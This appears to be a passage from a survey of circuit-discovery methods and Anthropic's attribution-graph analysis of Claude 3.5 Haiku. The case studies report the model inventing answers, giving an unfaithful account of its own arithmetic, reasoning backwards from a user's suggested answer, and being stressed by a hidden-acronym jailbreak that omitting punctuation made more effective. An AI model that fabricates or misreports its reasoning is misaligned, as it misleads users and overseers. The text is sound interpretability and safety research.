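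The metric affects which kinds of component the search keeps. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with logit difference as the metric, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them does not lower that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

ACDC is also slow, because every test requires another run of the model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) timed it on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. A search using 200 examples took more than five hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Doubling the number of examples slightly more than doubled the time.

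### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in an activation changes. Training a neural network relies on the same calculation, and one backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for all the edges. The score for an edge is

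**score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation**

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose an edge carries two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.8, −0.4). The first number falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 0.5, so the score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4. EAP predicts that cutting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.4.

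A researcher runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, makes one backward pass, and averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts. The method ranks all the edges by the absolute value of their scores. The researcher then chooses how many to keep, so one search can produce circuits of any size. The choice of metric and corrupted prompts still matters, but the researcher doesn't have to set a threshold during the search. On the 200 examples that took ACDC more than five hours, EAP took 21 seconds.

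EAP is fast because it assumes that the metric changes linearly, which is often wrong. Syed and colleagues checked its estimates against real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, EAP matched the circuits people found by hand better overall than ACDC did. Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone in their test.

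EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. EAP also scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, so it can miss edges that duplicate each other, just as tests on single heads miss redundant heads.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A single gradient can miss an important edge even when no other edge duplicates it. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

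Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, uses

**score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (1/m) Σ gradient at step k**

where k runs from 1 to m. With five steps, the activation in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first of these points and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2. The score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still off, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. More steps would bring the score closer to −1.

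In a real model, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' token embeddings, for example 20% clean and 80% corrupted, and measures the gradients on each blend. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so the method takes at most about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a blended input differs from its output on the clean one. Researchers make the same choices as for EAP and also choose the number of steps.

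Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. An edge is useful only if the circuit connects it to both the input and the output, so after each search they removed the edges that weren't connected to both. For subject–verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. EAP-IG avoided the problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

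On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching soon exceeded 0.8. Its estimates correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did, but were not consistently closer to them. Hanna and colleagues attribute its advantage over EAP to closer agreement with real patching on the 50 or so most important edges.

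Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every gradient equal weight, although an activation rarely moves at an even pace as the input changes. Their newer method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step. With the same metric, an activation might pass through 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 3 in five steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, with gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 at the start of the steps. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.8, by the total change of 3 and gets 2.4, although the metric rises by only 1. CEAP gets the correct value, 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.

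Wu and colleagues proved that when the outputs of several branches simply add up, CEAP always ranks a branch higher if cutting it changes the total more. EAP-IG can get this order wrong. In tests on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP was as efficient as EAP-IG and its circuits were about as faithful. When they repeated the search with fresh samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

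### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC and the attribution methods consider edges individually, although the value of one edge can depend on which others remain. Bhaskar and colleagues instead choose all the edges together by optimisation. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1. At 0.7, the receiving component gets 70% of the clean activation and 30% of the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

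**KL(model ‖ circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²**

Here s is the share of edges the masks have removed, and t is the target share, which rises during training. The two λ values control how strongly the search pushes towards the target, and they also adjust during training. At the end, mask values above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which leaves an ordinary circuit. The user chooses the target, the length of training, the cut-off and the corrupted prompts. The result is one circuit rather than a ranking, so a researcher who wants a different size has to train again.

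Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on the version of IOI with many templates. Each method had to cut 96.6% of the edges, leaving about 1,100. The table gives the search time in seconds, then the KL divergence from the model, where lower is better.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s; 0.92 | 40,759 s; 0.88 | not run |
| EAP | 21 s; 3.47 | 43 s; 3.66 | 12,260 s; 3.78 |
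| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s; 0.25 | 2,931 s; 0.22 | 3,042 s; 0.20 |

Edge Pruning takes nearly the same time in each column because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. The comparison puts EAP at some disadvantage, since it has to rank edges by a metric other than the KL divergence in the table. But Edge Pruning also outperformed ACDC, which can minimise KL directly. The margin was wide on this task and on Greater-Than, and much smaller on a single-template version of IOI and a task about gendered pronouns. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that methods that consider one edge at a time are good enough when the task is very simple.

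The method also works on much larger models, but it takes a lot of computing power. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 chips to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta whose graph has 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". The search returned 1,041 edges, or 0.03% of the total, when the prompt contained only instructions, and 1,464 when it also contained worked examples. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism with both prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of these circuits, because even a thousand edges are too many to interpret easily.

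### A learned search and a common toolkit

All these methods start afresh for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tested whether a program could learn a general search procedure using reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards for good results. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small's graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The program then cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 of these at a time, or all the remaining edges out of one component, until it decides to stop. One run of the model after each action measures faithfulness as f = 1 − KL/KL₀, where KL₀ is the divergence with every edge cut. The reward for an action is the change in

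**w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)**

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, τ is now the target faithfulness, and w and λ are weights. With invented weights of 1 and 20, cutting 30 edges earns 0.01. If those cuts also push faithfulness from the target of 0.90 down to 0.89, they cost 0.20, so the program does better to keep the edges.

Khadka trained a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. Khadka then used the policy, without further training, to search for circuits behind seven new behaviours. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Brief extra training on the syllogism raised this to 0.92 and shrank the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

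The next table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets. EAP-IG has no figure in brackets because choosing edges from its scores takes no further runs. The syllogism figure for MechRL is for the policy after extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
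| Greater-Than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Python documentation | 502 (19,940) | 2,000 | 725 (2,448) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | target not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, its best circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.72. Khadka concedes that the learned policy neither finds the smallest circuits nor uses the least compute. The bracketed figures exclude about 600,000 runs to train the policy and about 40,000 to adapt it to each new behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs to search from scratch.

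The policy learned something beyond the EAP-IG ranking. For nine of the ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made from the same number of top-scoring edges, and 30 to 50% of the edges it kept were not among those top-scoring edges. But it can select only from the initial 3,000 edges. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it required a starting set of about 16,000.

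In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, a library that lets researchers run and compare thirteen search algorithms through one interface. They class six as stable, including ACDC, EAP and the recommended default, EAP-IG, after testing them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They have checked the other seven only on the IOI task in GPT-2. Users can score whole heads and MLP layers or, with every stable method except ACDC, individual neurons.

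Among the other stable methods, EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight path between the prompts with one that adapts to the model, to avoid regions where the gradient is flat. According to Seth and colleagues, it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. IBCircuit learns a mask, like Edge Pruning, while CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both forward through the model. Neither IBCircuit nor CD-T needs corrupted prompts. This is a practical advantage because most of the other methods compare activations position by position, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT can write corrupted prompts automatically, for example by swapping one person's name for another, and by default it discards pairs whose lengths differ.

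### What the searches optimise

ACDC, Edge Pruning and MechRL use the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's. Edge Pruning and MechRL add terms for the number of edges. None of these terms depends on the correct answer, so a search can reach a perfect score on a model that is always wrong.

EAP and EAP-IG often use the logit difference, which involves a particular answer that the user chooses. That answer need not be a good one. One of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied measures gender bias. For "The nurse said that", the metric is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", so a faithful circuit reproduces the model's stereotype.

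These methods also rank edges by the size of their effect, so an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as highly as one that helps. Hanna and colleagues note that keeping only the edges with the most helpful effects would produce a circuit that performs better. But that circuit would describe the model less accurately, because it would leave out components that influence the model.

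The same problem arises if a user adds task accuracy to the objective, for example by training an edge mask against an answer key. The search would then favour circuits that do the task well, including circuits that do it better than the model, so their accuracy would not be an estimate of the model's.

Researchers can instead report accuracy after the search, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for CodeLlama-13B. With instructions alone, the model answered 82% of the test questions correctly and its circuit answered 79.25% correctly. The circuit and the model gave the same answer on 90% of the questions. If the model had been right on all of the other 10%, the circuit's accuracy would have been ten points lower than the model's instead of 2.75, so the model must have been wrong on some of them.

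Searches more often account for correctness through the choice of prompts. Before a search begins, CircuitKIT checks whether the model answers correctly often enough for the data to be suitable. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) compared prompts that the model could complete correctly with altered prompts that had no correct completion, and looked for heads whose outputs followed patterns found only in the first group. This took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and needed no importance metric. The method can show which heads are active when a task has an answer, but the comparison leaves out prompts with a correct answer that the model fails to give.

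*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) shows how much this selection can leave out. The study used EAP-IG to examine whether four models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" was meant to call for a thing. A pair counted as correct only if the model favored the right kind of continuation for both sentences. The models got 45 to 50% of 9,532 pairs right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Following standard practice, the researchers searched for circuits using only the pairs each model got right by a clear margin. The resulting circuits reached 85% faithfulness with between 1.74% and about 13% of the edges, but both the search and the faithfulness score excluded the roughly half of pairs that the models got wrong.

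## Tracing features in a production model

The heads and MLP layers that an automated search returns are hard to interpret because each one usually does several unrelated jobs, depending on the text. Even a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, built small artificial models to study this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), part of their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

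Anthropic's later work replaces neurons with learned features and traces how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The second paper's case studies include a failure that matters in ordinary use, in which the model makes up an answer instead of responding that it has none.

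### From neurons to features

Researchers learn features by training a second, much wider network, called a sparse dictionary, on the activations of the first. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

**z = f(E·h + b)**

**output = D·z + c**

The vector h holds activations from the model, and each entry of z is one feature. The function f sets negative or weak values to zero. E, D, b and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the output. There are often 32 times as many features as entries in h, which would mean 24,576 features at one layer of GPT-2 small. Training usually penalises inaccurate output and feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most and checks which output tokens it makes more likely.

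A dictionary trained to reconstruct its own input is a sparse autoencoder. It shows which concepts are present in the activations but not how the model computes with them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

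Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But the original model may use several steps there, in which case the simpler graph describes a different mechanism.

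### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one token on one prompt. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph should show whether the model identified Texas as an intermediate step.

The first step is to build a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for the MLP layers. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To avoid easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a replacement model would reproduce the original's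 mistakes.

To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, and add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, including its wrong answers. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach their answers in the same way.

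With these values frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

**edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t**

The weight sums the contributions of every path from the directions s writes to the direction t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges, and t becomes active if that sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so its edge is 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total is 1.9. With a threshold of 1, the Texas feature is active, but without the Dallas feature the total would be 0.4 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

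Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through all possible paths. In one version, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence between every pair of nodes is

**B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I**

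where I is the identity matrix. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the final logit, that path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.2. A direct edge worth 0.1 would raise it to 0.3. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine nodes in ten. Taking absolute values means that a feature can stay in the graph because it pushes strongly against the model's answer.

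A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features with related roles by hand into "supernodes". For the Dallas prompt, the resulting diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and a path from "capital" to "say a capital", both leading to "say Austin". It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on Haiku itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step on this prompt, although the shortcut also operated.

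### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku also uses parallel paths to add two-digit numbers. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for totals near 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, so its explanation could not be used to check how it had computed the answer.

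The interventions roughly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of the features for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, which kept the tens digit and ended in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. If the same rule held for the final 9 in 59, reversing those features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The circuit correctly predicted that the last digit would change in each case, but did not reliably predict the new digit.

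### Why the model makes up answers

Before a language model becomes a chat assistant, its training rewards plausible continuations of text. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sport usually comes next in such a sentence. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to answer.

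Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chat dialogue in general activate this group directly, so declining appears to be the default. A second group responds to unfamiliar names and strengthens the refusal. Features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, so when the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive or weak and the model can answer "Basketball".

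To test this account, the researchers switched the features on and off in several questions:

| Question about | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate known-entity and known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
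| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

Haiku gave a false answer to the Karpathy question without any intervention. It credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper in his field was a reasonable guess.

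This is the best case for circuit analysis as a way to study reliability. It explains a real failure, and the researchers could cause made-up answers and prevent one by changing the features it identifies. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders had also found features for known and unknown entities that affected whether a model answered. The explanation suggests looking for more errors in questions about obscure facts about familiar people.

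Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model decline to name Jordan's sport, but it did not. Most of the other interventions had interesting effects only when they pushed features far beyond their normal levels.

Two other case studies show how knowing a mechanism can help predict which prompts will make a model fail. In one, a prompt hid a dangerous request in the first letters of several words. Haiku spelled out the hidden word, began to comply, and refused only after its first full sentence. The graph suggested that starting a new sentence helped trigger the refusal, so the researchers asked for a response without punctuation, which made the hidden request somewhat more effective. In the other, they asked for the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly, and the prompt included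 an answer that the user claimed to have worked out. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

### From an explanation to an error rate

Measuring the model's error rate still requires checking its answers, because neither the Karpathy explanation nor these predictions provide one. The circuit could help someone choose which questions to ask, but the resulting rate would cover only this kind of error. Even when a model has learned about both a person and the relevant facts, it can answer incorrectly for some other reason.

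The explanation doesn't provide a threshold for warning that an answer is false. The known-answer features were active both when the model was right about Jordan and when it was wrong about Karpathy, so their presence alone doesn't separate the two cases. They were weaker on the Karpathy question, which might be useful, but the difference could reflect the topic, since one question was about sport and the other about academic papers. If an alarm went off whenever these features fell below half their level on the Jordan question, it would take tests on many other questions to learn how many false answers it caught and how many correct answers about less famous athletes it flagged. Researchers have since trained classifiers on attribution graphs to detect errors, which tests more directly whether the graphs contain a usable signal.

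Each graph also applies to only one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that, by default, it includes only active features. The Karpathy answer depended on "can't answer" features being inactive when they should have been active. A graph of that answer alone would not have shown this. The researchers knew to look for those features because they had compared questions about known and unknown people.

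The time required makes it hard to close this gap by tracing more prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually gets the overall picture from a graph within one to two hours, plus time for experiments. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours before any experiments, far longer than checking 1,000 short factual answers.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers call them a biased sample. Each example establishes that a mechanism operated in a particular context, but together they can't show how common that mechanism is. The researchers also say that even in the successful cases, the published account covers only a small fraction of what the model did.

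Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes, which affect other features but whose own values the graph doesn't explain. In an example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. The traceable share can be much lower on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see features that led to the refusal but not what had activated them. Mistakes are to be expected on unusual inputs, so the method may explain least in the cases where an explanation would be most useful.

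The other large gap is attention. The graph includes the information that attention heads move, but it doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do, because the method freezes the attention patterns. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier one. It leaves out the matching of the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works and which older methods could explain.

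The same gap affects questions of fact. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after that letter, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. They later found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions confirmed that these features matter. The most important step for reliability, how the model works out which option should activate them, remains unclear.

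The influences the graph does show may also differ from those in the model. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence calculated from the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph predicted well which effects would be large. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the differences grew with each layer after that. In the case studies, the researchers typically changed several features at once and reported the layer where the intervention worked best, which is a lenient test.

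Lindsey and colleagues see a "very significant likelihood" that a safety audit using the method would miss the computation that matters. They would treat an audit that found nothing wrong as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Replications and open tools

Outside researchers could not repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, so work on open models has been important. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters and runs interventions on them. It needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset and a metric. People without their own hardware can use it through Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that visitors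 could now run interventions on the site too.

The library relies on pretrained transcoders, and training them takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 chip. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs.

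A joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collected replications and extensions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, whose mechanism researchers had already described. Goodfire concluded that the method could find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but saw hints that it breaks the mechanism down differently from the earlier account. Tests like this are valuable because researchers can compare the graph with an account reached by other means.

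Learned features may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Haiku case studies using ordinary neurons and obtained similar results. Neurons are generally harder to interpret, but they require no separate training and introduce no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues had expected neuron graphs to be useful, although their learned features scored substantially better than neurons on every measure they tried.

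Other projects address the known gaps. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in the tracing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically, which would reduce the human labour per graph. Researchers have also applied the method to models that process images, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), and to models that generate them, in *DifFRACT* (2026).

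### Interference weights

A description that held for every prompt would solve the coverage problem. Transcoders seem to offer one, because part of the connection between two features doesn't depend on the prompt. Researchers calculate this part, called a virtual weight, by multiplying the direction one feature writes by the direction the other reads. In principle, they could read the model's whole procedure from these weights without tracing any prompts.

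Many virtual weights are misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some connection. The weight between two features can be large even if they are never active together. Anthropic researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The original reason for building graphs one prompt at a time was to avoid these weights.

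*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, it correctly completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", although the largest direct weight from "IN" promoted "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. The prediction was still correct because other paths outweighed that connection.

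They scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, using an estimate of the KL divergence. Helpfulness measures how much removing it raises the loss, so a weight that makes predictions worse has negative helpfulness, however large its effect. Unlike the scores in most circuit searches, helpfulness depends on the token that actually came next. But it is averaged over a large body of text, and a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the score doesn't show whether the weight is helping on the current prompt.

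Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 1% in the typical probability of the correct token. Removing 85% increased it by just under 0.1 nats. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but in the middle of the range, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

The remaining model was still too large to understand. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, and Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of weights would be left to interpret in this one-layer model. They doubt that a better score for individual weights would help much, and think progress will require a different set of units.

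## Controlled tests of whether a circuit is the right one

Hand analysis, automated search and attribution graphs all produce a proposed circuit, which researchers usually judge by a faithfulness score. They can test how reliable that score is by keeping the circuit fixed and changing how they measure faithfulness. They can also build a model around a circuit they designed, so that they know the correct answer in advance.

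### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders made the general case in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). They listed six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
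- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their score of 87% by replacing whole heads with averages at the token positions outside their circuit. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used values from another prompt instead of averages (resampling), and also when they ignored the circuit's token positions. It rose when they ablated edges instead of heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which used specific edges at specific positions, gave a median well above 100%.

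The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

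Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts, or with its value on one of them, keeps whatever information those prompts share, which in IOI includes the fact that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore treat the choice of ablation as part of the task's definition. They recommend zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and averages if it should cover only the choice between the two names.

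The choice between nodes and edges can have an even larger effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used ACDC to find circuits in Pythia models for copying a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Most researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search cut. Testing these circuits that way raised their apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. On IOI, by contrast, keeping only the selected edges had raised the score, perhaps because some of the extra connections suppress the answer.

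The metric matters too, because logit difference covers only the two candidate answers, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Some invented probabilities show how far apart the two can be, treating all other words as one token:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Circuit | 10% | 1% | 89% |

Both rows give "Mary" ten times the probability of "John", so the logit difference is the same and the circuit looks perfectly faithful by that measure. But the KL divergence is 0.58, because the circuit has mostly lost the information that a name comes next.

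Circuit scores also depend on the choice of ablation in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, tests its circuits with values from corrupted prompts. When the test used average values instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Because the choice of ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods, Seth and colleagues designed CircuitKIT to report six checks on a circuit.

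### Hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of these describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit may win between 40 and 60% of the time.
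- Independence: after the circuit's removal, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the intact model does. If the two still rise and fall together, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much a useless edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting an edge from each. An edge fails if cutting it does not have a larger effect than at least 90% of those cuts.

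Equivalence is a strict standard. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would have nearly perfect faithfulness but would lose every comparison. The tests for equivalence and independence can also be too lenient, because a circuit passes whenever no difference is detected. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference.

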